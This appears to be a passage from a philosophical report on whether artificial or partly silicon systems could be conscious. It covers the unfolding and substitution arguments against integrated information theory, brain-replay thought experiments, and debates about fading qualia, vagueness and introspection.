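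Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious artificial system would need something physically like these large-scale patterns, along with senses and a point of view, and that this requires new hardware. He doesn't think it would have to be alive, or even made of the same materials as a brain. The table compares his proposal with IIT.

| Replacement | Integrated information theory | Oscillations or fields |
|---|---|---|
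| 5. A neuron for a chip | Preserved, if the chip acts as a single part like the neuron | Probably preserved, since one neuron contributes very little |
| 6. A region for a circuit with the same boundary signals | Depends on the connections inside the circuit | Depends on whether the circuit takes part in the patterns |
| 7. The brain for hardware organised like its neurons | Could be preserved | Preserved only if the hardware has similar large-scale patterns |
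| 8. The brain for a program on a conventional computer | Not preserved | Not preserved |

### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue against IIT with their own replacement case, which relies on the fact that a feedforward network can give the same outputs for the same inputs as a network with loops.

A small example uses an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One circuit has a single gate that receives a new input *x* at every step, together with its own last output:

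*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) XOR *y*(*t*−1)

If the output starts at 0, then after three steps it is *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub> XOR *x*<sub>3</sub>. An engineer can get the same result with two gates in a row and no signals travelling backwards. The first gate combines *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the second combines that result with *x*<sub>3</sub>.

| x<sub>1</sub> x<sub>2</sub> x<sub>3</sub> | Loop, step 1 | Loop, step 2 | Loop, step 3 | Feedforward, first gate | Feedforward, output |
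|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two circuits always give the same answer. The feedforward circuit even produces the same intermediate values, using a different gate for each step instead of reusing one gate as the loop does. Yet its φ is zero, while Doerig and colleagues say that any system with loops has φ above zero. The feedforward circuit needs another gate for each further input, so it must be much larger than the loop to match it over many inputs.

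Mathematicians have proved that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as anyone likes. Doerig and colleagues infer that a surgeon could in principle replace the sound-processing part of a woman's brain with a feedforward implant. The rest of her brain would receive the same signals, and she would still say how much she enjoyed the sound of the rain. If that part of the brain can't be separated from the rest, they say, the argument still works if the whole brain is replaced with a feedforward one.

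Their conclusion rests on four premises. First, scientists study consciousness through physical measurements based on people's reports. Second, any network with loops has a feedforward equivalent. Third, an experiment can distinguish systems with the same inputs and outputs only by measuring what happens inside them. Stimulating the brain with electrodes doesn't help distinguish them, because the electrodes only supply another input. Fourth, scientists can't assume that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, since the relation between the two is what they are trying to discover.

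If supporters of IIT accept that the woman with the implant still hears the rain, IIT is false. If they say her experience has changed, they are relying on a difference that no experiment of this kind could detect, which Doerig and colleagues think puts the theory outside science.

The mismatch also works in the other direction. Suppose a feedforward network computes some function *F* in two stages, *f*<sub>α</sub> and then *f*<sub>β</sub>. An engineer can insert a device with a very high φ between them. If the device transforms its input by a reversible function *g*, a further feedforward network can undo the change:

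*f*<sub>β</sub> ∘ *g*<sup>−1</sup> ∘ *g* ∘ *f*<sub>α</sub> = *F*

Here each function acts on the result of the one to its right. The output is unchanged, but φ is now as high as the engineer wants. By choosing a suitable device, the engineer could build a machine that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that correlations with brain activity can't confirm any theory of this kind, because the process that supposedly produces consciousness needn't accompany any particular behaviour. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT undermines itself, because it starts from claims about what experience is like, yet we can't trust people's reports of their experience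 if it makes no difference to what they say.

That serious objection resembles Chalmers's objection to Joe, but it doesn't show that function at the level of neurons is what matters for consciousness. The feedforward implant has a different organisation from the tissue it replaces, so organisational invariance at that level doesn't imply that the woman would still consciously hear. If the unfolding argument works, it supports a much coarser functionalism.

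The argument may also leave out something important about time, because it treats an experiment as an input at one moment and an output at a later one. *Time consciousness* suggests that this assumption is central to the dispute. Someone who thinks that experience unfolds continuously will want to know what happens between the two moments, and she can't learn that from matching outputs.

### Kleiner and Hoel's substitution argument

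Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, think the problem affects far more than IIT. They call their more general argument "the substitution argument", using the term more narrowly than this report has so far.

Testing a theory of consciousness involves two kinds of data. From data about a system's internal workings, *i*, the theory predicts a set of possible experiences, *pred*(*i*). From the system's reports or other behaviour, *r*, an experimenter infers which experience it is having, *inf*(*r*). If the inferred experience isn't among the predicted ones, the theory fails the test. The argument then runs as follows:

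1. Take any system that gives a report *r* and has internal data *i*.
2. If the theory is informative at all, there are other internal data, *i*′, for which it predicts a set of experiences that doesn't overlap with the first.
3. If reports are independent of internal workings, some possible system has *i*′ but still gives the report *r*.
4. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, because the reports are the same.
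5. That experience can't belong to both sets, so there is a mismatch in at least one case.

Since such a substitution is possible for any report, Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Someone could, for example, replace a looped network with a feedforward one, or a brain with a suitable program that gives the same reports.

A theorist could avoid the mismatch by tying predictions to reports so closely that they always change together. For example, she could say that to be conscious is simply to behave as if one were conscious. A theory that allows the mismatch is already false, but hers would be untestable, because no possible experiment could count against it.

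Ganesh (2020) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that a broad class of functionalist theories allows no such substitutions. Hoel answers a similar reply by arguing that a theory is untestable if its predictions have to change whenever the reports do.

Hoel also gives a new argument against functionalist theories. For any function *f* that a computer can calculate, there is a shortest program that calculates it. Suppose a theorist thinks that Dave is conscious because his brain runs a certain program for *f*. If she makes a different prediction about a machine running the shortest program for *f*, the mismatch between prediction and inference returns. If she makes the same prediction about every program for *f*, her predictions depend only on *f*. The experimenter's inferences also depend on *f*, so Hoel concludes that the theory is trivial.

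The last step seems too quick, because two people can rely on the same information and disagree about what it shows. A theorist might use everything a patient would do in many situations to predict that he can't see the left side of a screen, while an experimenter infers from a single button press that he can. An experiment could therefore count against a theory that depends only on behaviour.

Hoel uses the argument to deny that current language models are conscious, but he thinks it may not apply to human beings because they keep learning. A look-up table or a fixed feedforward network always responds to the same input in the same way, whereas a brain may respond differently the second time. So a fixed system can't replace a learning one in an experiment that tests learning. He admits he hasn't ruled out every substitute. An implant that could learn would presumably be a better replacement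 for the woman's auditory cortex, as Cao's account of how neurons change would also suggest.

### Are reports the only evidence?

These arguments depend on the assumption that a report is equally good evidence of experience whatever produces it. Usher and colleagues reject this. They trust what someone says about her experience if there is no reason to think she is lying, if nothing has damaged the connection between her experience and her speech, and if she is like us in the relevant ways, including the structure of her brain. A woman with a looped visual cortex meets these conditions, but a feedforward robot doesn't meet the last one. They add that the human cerebellum, which is largely feedforward, plays no particular role in producing consciousness.

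They also think scientists rely on their own experience more than Doerig and colleagues admit. If an alert woman looks straight at a bright, clear picture, researchers can reasonably infer without asking her that she sees it, because they would see it themselves.

Usher and colleagues suggest testing the importance of feedback directly, which would avoid circular reasoning because nobody would have to assume IIT to interpret the result. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt feedback in one area of the brain and see whether they or other volunteers feel a difference. For now, Usher and colleagues would test theories only on people.

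This seems a sensible way to study human consciousness. Scientists don't usually ignore the insides of what they study, and the theorem doesn't require them to treat a person's report and a robot's as equally reliable. But the proposed experiment wouldn't settle what happens to the woman with the implant. Disrupting feedback changes which neurons fire, so it disrupts a function as well as a physical structure, whereas a feedforward implant removes only the loops and preserves the signals to the rest of the brain. Hoel also objects that restricting the tests in this way makes a theory fragile, because only an artificial limit protects it from counterexamples.

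Usher and colleagues also argue that the unfolding argument proves too much, because it would make every theory based on algorithms unscientific as well. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, just as different networks can, and Block's look-up machine is an extreme example. If scientists could use only inputs and outputs, they couldn't tell which algorithm a mind uses.

Herzog and colleagues answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that a look-up table that copies a global workspace is itself a global workspace, if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues don't see how looking up an answer and broadcasting information could be the same algorithm. If the two count as the same only because they lead to the same behaviour, the resulting view is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism.

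Another version of the unfolding argument replaces the feedforward network with a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a real brain. Usher and colleagues compare the robot example with Block's thought experiment about the population of China, since both involve a strange system that behaves like a person. Block used his to cast doubt on functionalism, while the robot example is supposed to support it. Usher and colleagues think that if Block's thought experiment is inconclusive, the robot example should be too.

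### Replaying a brain's activity

In all these cases, a system's internal workings change but its outputs stay the same. In another kind of thought experiment, every neuron's activity stays the same and only what causes that activity changes.

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines scientists keeping a man's brain alive in a bath and stimulating it to give him pleasant experiences. After the brain splits in two, a device gives each half the impulses it would have received from the other. The scientists then divide the brain further, until every neuron has its own bath and a device that makes it fire at the right times. Each neuron does what it would have done in the man's head, but no neuron affects any other.

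If the man's experience survives the first division, it is hard to say which later one would end it. But if it survives them all, neurons scattered across the world could give him a single experience without interacting. That is close to absurd, which suggests that experience depends on neurons' influence on one another as well as on their activity.

*Does neural computation feel like something?*, by Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum, makes this conclusion harder to accept. They simulated a visual system with five connected neurons and two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes, which made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switched on only one node, and only one neuron fired. The researchers use this network as a stand-in for whatever computation experience might need, so their argument doesn't require five neurons to be conscious.

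They recorded the voltage in each neuron during green light and then played the recording back in two ways. In the *feedforward* replay, the recording overrode the neurons' own activity. In the *feedback* replay, a voltage clamp, a common laboratory device, compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and added current only if they differed. When the light was red, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

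When the light was green, the clamp had nothing to correct, so it added no current and the neurons made one another fire exactly as they would have without it. But the network could no longer respond differently to another colour. If the light had been red, the clamp would have forced the neurons to act as if it were green. The clamp had therefore changed the computation without changing the activity or its causes.

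Someone who thinks experience depends on the computation seems forced to say that switching on the idle clamp alters or ends it. She might reply that the clamp isn't part of the brain, so the brain's own organisation is still there. Gidon and colleagues answer that showing the subject a red light would reveal the difference, because the clamp prevents the network from entering states it could otherwise have reached. They also compare the clamp with a pair of glasses that turn everything green. The glasses prevent the same alternative activity, but they do so by limiting the inputs, without changing how the network responds to each one.

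IIT has the same implication, because φ depends on what the parts could do. Gidon and colleagues think the clamp would greatly reduce φ, since it restricts how the neurons can respond. They don't regard this as a formal problem for the theory, because its supporters identify consciousness with what a system is rather than what it is doing. It is still strange that equipment that would act only if something went wrong could take away a woman's experience of green while she correctly pressed the button to report seeing it.

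The table compares these theories with two other possibilities. One is that only the electrical activity matters. The other is that the neurons must actually cause one another's activity, but it doesn't matter what else they could have done.

| What experience depends on | The recording overrides the neurons | The clamp is on but does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation or functional organisation | Altered or lost | Altered or lost |
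| Integrated information | Altered or lost | Altered or lost |
| Electrical activity or its field | Preserved, if the replay also reproduces the field | Preserved |
| Neurons actually causing one another's activity | Lost | Preserved |

The verdicts in the bottom row are the most natural. They also fit Harry Frankfurt's example about moral responsibility. Someone secretly implants a device in Jones's brain to make sure he commits a certain crime, but Jones decides to commit it on his own and the device does nothing. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Perhaps an unused clamp is equally irrelevant to what someone feels.

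But a functionalist can't give this answer if she relies on Chalmers's reply to Putnam, which depends on what the rock would have done in other circumstances. To use the bottom row, she would have to explain why the rock's states don't count, and do so without appealing to circumstances that never arise. She would also have to explain what makes one neuron the cause of another's firing without appealing to what would have happened if the first had not fired.

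Gidon and colleagues suggest looking instead at "natural counterfactuals", the ways a physical system would respond to changes in conditions such as temperature, acidity or pressure. A neuron and a chip might do the same work at body temperature but behave very differently at 60 degrees. The clamp leaves these differences in place, so on this view it needn't affect experience. Natural counterfactuals would distinguish a brain from a computer, but it is hard to see why the way a neuron would behave at 60 degrees should affect what a woman sees when her brain is at 37.

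## What would happen to experience near the line?

Anyone who thinks that Robot, Dave's silicon isomorph, feels nothing has to say what happens to experience in the systems between them, which are part neuron and part chip. Dave's experience might vanish all at once, or it might grow gradually fainter. There might be less and less of it while its quality stays the same. Or there might be a stage at which it is neither true nor false that he has any experience. Chalmers built the fading argument on only the first two of these possibilities.

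### Sudden loss

Chalmers has two complaints about a sudden loss: it would need a break in the laws of nature, and any point for the break would be arbitrary. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, question the assumption behind the first complaint, that an abrupt change needs an abrupt cause. Mogensen sets out their example, in which *H* is the vividness of a person's experience and *L* depends on how many neurons are active:

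d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>

Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. As long as *L* stays above −0.25, vividness can settle at a level above 0.7. Once *L* drops below −0.25, it can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron could end experience.

Mogensen replies that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. Even if it did, *H* would fall through every value between 0.7 and zero, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether that takes a second or a month. When *L* is just below −0.25, *H* falls very slowly at first. So for a while Dave would have faded experience, just as Joe does.

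Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, considers a comparison with freezing. Water cools with little visible change and then turns to ice, but many of its other properties change at the same time, so that you can rest a coin on it, for example. In Dave's series, his abilities stay the same by stipulation, so his experience would have to disappear on its own.

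How damaging the complaint about natural law is depends on what experience is. If experience is something over and above the brain, a law has to connect the two, and a sharp cut-off would put a jump in that law. An identity theorist, who holds that experiences are brain processes, needs no such law. If there were an exact number of hairs at which a man became bald, losing one hair could make him bald without any jump in the laws of physics. But this doesn't answer the complaint about arbitrariness, and going from a throbbing headache to nothing seems a far bigger change than going from not quite bald to bald.

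### Less experience of the same quality

If experience faded gradually, Joe would see tepid pink but exclaim about bright red. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) describes how experience could dwindle without anyone making Joe's mistake.

Bostrom begins with two brains in exactly the same state of severe pain. He argues that there are two pains, not one, because otherwise copying a brain in agony would add no suffering and could not be morally wrong for that reason. The amount of experience can therefore vary while its quality stays the same.

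Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience needn't be a whole number. For simplicity, he assumes that a computer running the right program would have experience. He imagines such a computer built from unreliable parts, each of which gives the right output only 99 per cent of the time, and supposes that on one lucky run they all get everything right. The machine then goes through the same states as a reliable one. If its parts had been purely random, it would not have been running the program, however lucky the outcome. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience switches off at an exact degree of reliability between these extremes. Sounds couldn't disappear before colours either, because every part is equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly as the parts become less reliable, so a machine might have 0.85 of a mind, with experience that feels just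 like a whole one's.

If Dave's experience dwindled like this, Joe would be right that the uniforms look bright red to him. He would have less of that experience, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. Bostrom claims only to have undermined an argument for organisational invariance, and thinks the principle might be plausible on other grounds.

Mogensen objects that this leaves the end of the series unexplained. If the quality of experience never changes, Robot is conscious after all. If it stays vivid until the last neuron is replaced and then disappears, the loss is sudden. Bostrom can fairly reply that the quantity of experience could already be down to a hundred-billionth of a mind by the last neuron, so the final drop to zero would be very small.

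More seriously, his example gives no reason to expect the quantity of experience to fall in Dave's case. The unreliable computer has less experience because its parts only loosely implement the program, whereas Dave's chips are as reliable as his neurons. Someone who thinks the quantity depends on living tissue needs a separate argument for that. They also have to accept that replacing half of a patient's neurons would halve the quantity of the patient's headache, even though it would hurt exactly as much as before.

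### Is the fading argument a sorites?

Some critics think the fading argument is just the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*, with neurons in place of grains of sand. Chalmers rightly replies that a sorites leaves out the cases in the middle, whereas his argument is about what experience would be like in them.

But things can be in the middle in different ways. Cooling coffee is lukewarm for a while, and lukewarm is a definite temperature. A shrinking heap passes through no such definite condition, and at some point it is just unclear whether it is still a heap. Chalmers imagines Joe's experience as like the lukewarm coffee, but Mogensen thinks an opponent can say that Joe is like the shrinking heap.

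### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen starts from a biological view on which experience is a kind of activity in neural tissue, just as water is liquid H<sub>2</sub>O and not whatever is clear and drinkable. He adds evidence, summarised by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, that conscious experience involves synchronised activity binding together neurons across the brain. Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of this activity couldn't be conscious, so the biological part is an addition. The argument then runs:

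1. Dave's whole experience of the basketball game is one brain-wide pattern of brain activity. Any clearly different experience would be a clearly different pattern.
2. The chips do what the neurons did, so the pattern stays the same throughout the series.
3. No system in the series therefore has the pattern that would constitute a fainter or murkier experience.
4. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact amount of neural tissue that a brain must contain.
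5. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether the system has Dave's vivid experience, and determinate that it has no other.
6. Near the end, the system is determinately not a brain, so it determinately has no experience.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else.

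This avoids the fading argument because nobody in the series definitely has faint experience while believing it to be vivid. Joe might still insist that he is conscious when it is indeterminate whether he is. But Chalmers's principle is about conscious, rational beings, and everyone who accepts that Robot lacks experience already accepts that Robot would also insist that it is conscious.

To illustrate the vagueness with invented numbers, suppose the acceptable ways of making "brain" precise set different minimum shares of neural tissue, spread evenly from 30 to 70 per cent. A system with 60 per cent neural tissue counts as a brain under three quarters of them, those with a minimum between 30 and 60 per cent. In general, a system with *p* per cent in this range counts as a brain under (*p* − 30)/40 of them.

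| Neural tissue | Share of thresholds it passes | Does it have Dave's vivid experience? | Does it have a fainter one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 3/4 | Indeterminate | No |
| 50% | 1/2 | Indeterminate | No |
| 40% | 1/4 | Indeterminate | No |
| 20% | 0 | No | No |

On one theory of vagueness, *supervaluationism*, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Mogensen suggests treating the share of these ways on which a sentence is true as its degree of truth. It would then be three-quarters true that the system with 60 per cent has Dave's experience. This differs from the system having three quarters of the experience, as on Bostrom's account, and from there being a 75 per cent chance that it has the experience.

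The theory has the awkward consequence that one of the replacements ended Dave's experience, although no claim that a particular replacement ended it is simply true. With a hundred billion neurons, the vague range covers forty billion of them, so a claim about a particular replacement is true on only about one threshold in forty billion. But some replacement ended his experience on *every* threshold, so the general claim is true. This sounds like sudden loss again, and Mogensen responds by defending sudden loss.

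### If the boundary is sharp but unknown

*Epistemicists* think vagueness is only ignorance. On their view, a brain stops being a brain at an exact point, though nobody can find it. If experience is brain activity, Dave's vivid experience ends at that point, when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron.

Mogensen thinks this is less strange than it sounds. He imagines rewriting the same sentence about a man's bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright in the last legible line as in the first. After that line, there is no sentence to describe them.

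Experience also represents things, such as a yellow shirt on a basketball court. Perhaps replacement degrades whatever does the representing, as pressing more lightly degrades handwriting, while the shirt Dave experiences stays equally bright until the end. Mogensen adds that people mostly learn what their experience is like by attending to what it represents. Someone who tries to examine her experience of a blue sky usually ends up attending to the blue of the sky. So if Joe's experience represents everything that Dave's does, it isn't baffling that Joe notices no difference.

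The analogy with fading writing shows that something can lose its content abruptly as it degrades gradually. But very faint writing stops being writing because a reader can no longer make out the letters, while the rest of Dave's system still uses the pattern in his head as well as ever. The exact boundary would also depend on what counts as a brain, and it is hard to believe that a headache would stop just because the system no longer counts as one.

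### Which neurons go first?

So far, the surgeons could be choosing neurons at random. Suppose instead that they start by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information. It seems a defender of biology should now say that Joe can hear the crowd but sees nothing. If so, Joe is badly wrong about his own experience, and the fading argument works again.

To avoid this, Mogensen needs *neural holism*, the claim that the parts of the pattern produce experience only by belonging to the whole. If that is right, the neurons that carry sound can't give Joe an experience of sound on their own. He has all of Dave's experience if the whole pattern counts as brain activity and none if it doesn't, and it may be indeterminate which.

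This doesn't imply that people with damage to the visual cortex keep their visual experience. The overall pattern in their brains contains no visual information, so it differs from Joe's, which still contains it.

The biological view and *phenomenal holism* together imply neural holism. Phenomenal holism is the view that a person's total experience comes first and its parts are conscious only as parts of it. *Counting Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) describes someone who tastes a madeleine while remembering the town of Combray, and for whom there is something it is like to have these experiences together. It cites a suggestion by Tim Bayne and Chalmers that such experiences are unified because they are parts of one more complex experience. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so he cannot easily object to this step.

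Holism implies that silicon chips can do the visual work in a conscious brain, which many defenders of biology won't like. The woman whose surgeons replace only her visual cortex still has a brain made mostly of neural tissue. On Mogensen's account, the overall pattern is therefore clearly brain activity, and she keeps all her old experience, including sight. Someone who thinks that each contributing cell must be alive can't accept this, and so can't use Mogensen's answer to the fading argument.

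Local theories of consciousness also conflict with holism. On Lamme's theory, activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. Replacing that region could then remove visual experience alone. Mogensen replies that these theories weaken the fading argument for a different reason. If local activity can be conscious without being available for report, then even people with healthy brains can misjudge their own experience, which makes Joe's mistake less surprising.

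That reply helps only partly. A person who sees more than she can report fails to report some of her experience, whereas Joe confidently describes a bright scene that he doesn't see. Mogensen also admits that it may be possible to reject holism without accepting a local theory. Block, probably the best-known defender of a biological view, favours something like Lamme's theory, so he would have to reject Chalmers's claim about introspection instead.

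### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

Unless vagueness is only ignorance of where a sharp line falls, Mogensen's account requires cases in which it is indeterminate whether there is any experience at all. Many philosophers think such cases are impossible. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this intuition with a light that may be dim but is still definitely on.

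Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp boundary separates conscious things from the rest, or some cases are indeterminate. Most people reject the first two options, which leaves a sharp boundary or indeterminacy.

A sharp boundary fits badly with most theories of consciousness, because they tie it to things that come in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. These abilities also evolved gradually. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a once popular view that experience is cognition "from the inside" and so arose gradually as sensing and learning evolved.

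Someone might reply that consciousness is like money. A person can have very little, but one penny is still definitely more than none. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have only a penny's worth of experience. A lizard's eyes take in a detailed scene, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. Ants and snails have fairly rich senses too. To find something with so little experience, we would have to go down to things as simple as thermostats, and calling those conscious is close to saying that everything is.

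The main objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that nobody can imagine one. If we try to imagine how things feel to a borderline conscious snail, we imagine either some faint feeling or nothing. Schwitzgebel thinks this is the wrong test, because asking what a borderline state is like assumes that it is definitely like something, in which case it isn't borderline. This is a bit like rejecting a shade between green and blue because no sample of it is definitely green.

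Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have developed this objection. Antony argues that to understand a vague word such as "bald", we must be able to picture a series of cases leading from one side to the other, such as men with less and less hair. He thinks we can't do this for consciousness without already assuming some theory of it. Simon argues that no physical description could show every competent speaker that something was a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments may reveal only the limits of our concept of consciousness. In 1500, people could talk about gold and living things without knowing the boundaries of either.

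This is a good reply for anyone who thinks experience has a physical basis. Mogensen goes further, saying that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question, since the biological view identifies experience with a form of brain activity, and "brain activity" is obviously vague. Tye tries to keep both intuitions by holding that all matter has a sharp ingredient of consciousness, and that only the arrangement needed to turn it into consciousness proper is vague. But this puts something mental, or nearly mental, in every particle.

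However, in the usual examples of borderline consciousness, such as a snail or a person falling asleep, we doubt whether there is experience because abilities are reduced. Joe can follow the game and argue about philosophy as well as Dave does. Accepting that snails are borderline cases therefore doesn't commit anyone to saying the same of Joe. To conclude that Joe is one too, we would already have to think that the material matters.

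### Can a vague line be principled?

A principle can be good even if the line it draws is vague. Doctors can't say exactly how many hours without sleep make a driver unsafe, but they have good evidence that lack of sleep impairs driving. Similarly, someone who thinks experience depends on neural tissue doesn't have to say whether the minimum is 49 or 51 per cent of the brain.

There may be no further fact to discover about whether a system near the line is conscious. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, which defends a version of global workspace theory, holds that any choice of how closely a system must resemble the human workspace is a stipulation. It adds that this doesn't matter, because on that theory no extra property appears when experience does. People who think experience is an extra property will find this harder to accept, especially if they are deciding whether to have the surgery.

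The philosopher David Papineau, whose view Schwitzgebel discusses, thinks it may also be indeterminate whether Robot is conscious, although Robot is at the far end of the series and has no neurons. He imagines a language with a word for whale oil, whose speakers start using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Their past use of the word doesn't settle whether it covers the new product. Papineau thinks "conscious" may be similar, because in ordinary life a neural state and its functional role always occur together, so nobody has had to choose which one the word refers to. Schwitzgebel is less sure, since he thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious feature that all our experiences share.

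Vagueness can't show that neural tissue is what matters, though, because the same defence works for rules with nothing else in their favour. Suppose someone claims that experience depends on having mostly the neurons one was born with, and a surgeon gradually replaces a woman's neurons with exact living copies. The pattern of activity stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether most of her neurons are original. By Mogensen's reasoning, no stage need involve faded experience, so the fading argument doesn't refute this rule either. Functionalists can use the same defence if a surgeon replaces Dave's neurons one by one with beads and timers that merely replay his brain's activity. Mogensen gives the opponent of silicon a way to avoid accepting a case like Joe's, but that opponent still needs evidence that having neurons matters in a way that having one's original neurons doesn't.

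## Could the altered person or an observer find the line?

To look for evidence that neurons matter, one could replace some of a patient's neurons and ask her whether anything has changed. Her answer is useful only if a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in her own experience. Both of Chalmers's arguments also assume this.

### Would she notice?

Chalmers claims that conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately if they have the necessary concepts and aren't distracted or irrational. Some philosophers hold that having an experience always puts someone in a position to know about it, a principle that Schwitzgebel calls *luminosity*. Joe's case would then be impossible, because no amount of reflection could show him that his experience had faded. But Schwitzgebel argues that neither introspection nor the analysis of concepts can show that luminosity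 is essential to consciousness, so someone who denies that silicon could preserve experience doesn't have to accept it.

Chalmers supports his weaker claim by noting that, in familiar cases, experience doesn't fade while abilities stay the same. A dog's colour experience, for example, is presumably less rich than a person's, but a dog is also worse at telling colours apart.

These cases can't show what would happen if a person's experience changed but the signals behind their judgement about it didn't. When a woman notices that a cataract has dimmed her sight, the parts of her brain she uses to make that judgement are receiving different signals from before. We have plenty of evidence that people notice changes of this kind, but none about how well they would notice a change in experience in Joe's case, where the signals are the same as before. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's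 Fading Qualia Argument*, endorses Block's remark that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". Chalmers could use the same remark to argue against the possibility of Joe, but familiar cases also provide no precedent for a brain that is half silicon.

### Could she notice but be unable to say so?

In Searle's thought experiment, a horrified patient notices that she is going blind but can't stop her own voice from telling the doctors that all is well. If this could happen, asking patients about their experience would be worse than useless, because the false answers would reassure the surgeons and they would carry on.

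Something a little like this happens in real operations. If a patient receives a drug that paralyses her muscles but too little anaesthetic, she may be awake and unable to tell anyone. She thinks that something is wrong, but the drug stops her nerves from moving her muscles. An observer with the right equipment could find both the brain activity behind that thought and the blockage.

In the silicon case, Chalmers argues, the patient would have no hidden horror to find. Except on a very strong form of dualism, a new belief has to make some difference to how a system works, even if it never affects behaviour, and the chips leave the organisation of her brain unchanged. Chalmers can just about imagine that a change of material might turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it much harder to believe that it could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into the thought that she is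 trapped in a horror film. The content of her thoughts would then depend on physical facts by an arbitrary rule, with the same organisation producing delight if it was made of neurons and despair if it was made of silicon.

This reply is convincing when each chip does the job of one neuron. It is less convincing when a circuit replaces a whole region and matches only the signals at its boundary, because almost anything could then be happening inside the circuit. Someone could perhaps design one that contained a terrified mind and still sent out the normal signals. But that would be an extra mind in the patient's head, and neither she nor her doctors would know about it.

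### Patients who are wrong about what they see

Some real patients are badly wrong about their experience. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain leaves a person blind, but she insists she can see. She may describe a visitor's clothes incorrectly and blame poor light. Other patients are paralysed on one side after a stroke but deny it, saying they have just moved an arm that is lying still.

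Chalmers thinks denial of blindness is irrelevant to Joe. Once the processes by which someone forms beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and she might as easily believe that she was Napoleon. But Joe talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions, and shows none of these patients' tendency to invent explanations.

Chalmers is right that the cases are different, but the comparison with Napoleon exaggerates how confused such patients have to be. Some people who deny their paralysis reason well about other things. One explanation of Anton's syndrome is that the brain areas a patient uses to describe what she sees no longer receive proper information from the damaged visual areas, and so don't detect that anything is missing. If so, faulty or missing information about one part of her experience can make someone drastically wrong about it without making her generally irrational.

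A better reason for setting these patients aside is that their behaviour reveals their mistakes. A woman with Anton's syndrome walks into the furniture, and her doctors conclude she is blind because she can't do what sighted people do. Joe can catch a ball and sort the uniforms by colour, so we can't use the doctors' method to find out whether he is wrong.

In *blindsight*, the mismatch is reversed. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess, they can often point to a light there or say which way it is moving. Blindsight isn't a precedent for Joe either, because these people's visual abilities are much poorer than normal, while Joe has all his abilities and claims to see vividly.

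Hypnosis provides a case without brain damage. David Duffy, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggests considering people who put a hand in painfully cold water after hypnosis. One might say that it is painful but doesn't hurt, and another that it isn't painful at all. They may be in pain and denying it, they may not be attending to the pain, or something may have blocked the signals before they felt any. A racing heart might suggest that they are suffering, but a heart can race without pain. We don't always know how to interpret even a healthy person's report when it conflicts with our other evidence, and Joe's case would be harder because none of our other evidence would conflict with his report.

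### Is Joe's introspection healthy?

Chalmers says that Joe is healthy, because he functions just as Dave does. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question, since someone who thinks the material matters to consciousness has no reason to define health by function.

A fuel gauge is a similar case. Suppose a mechanic replaces the float in a car's tank with a device that always signals "full". The gauge on the dashboard still works, and it responds to the signal exactly as it did when the tank really was full. But it now reads "full" even when the tank is empty, because the signal no longer depends on the fuel level.

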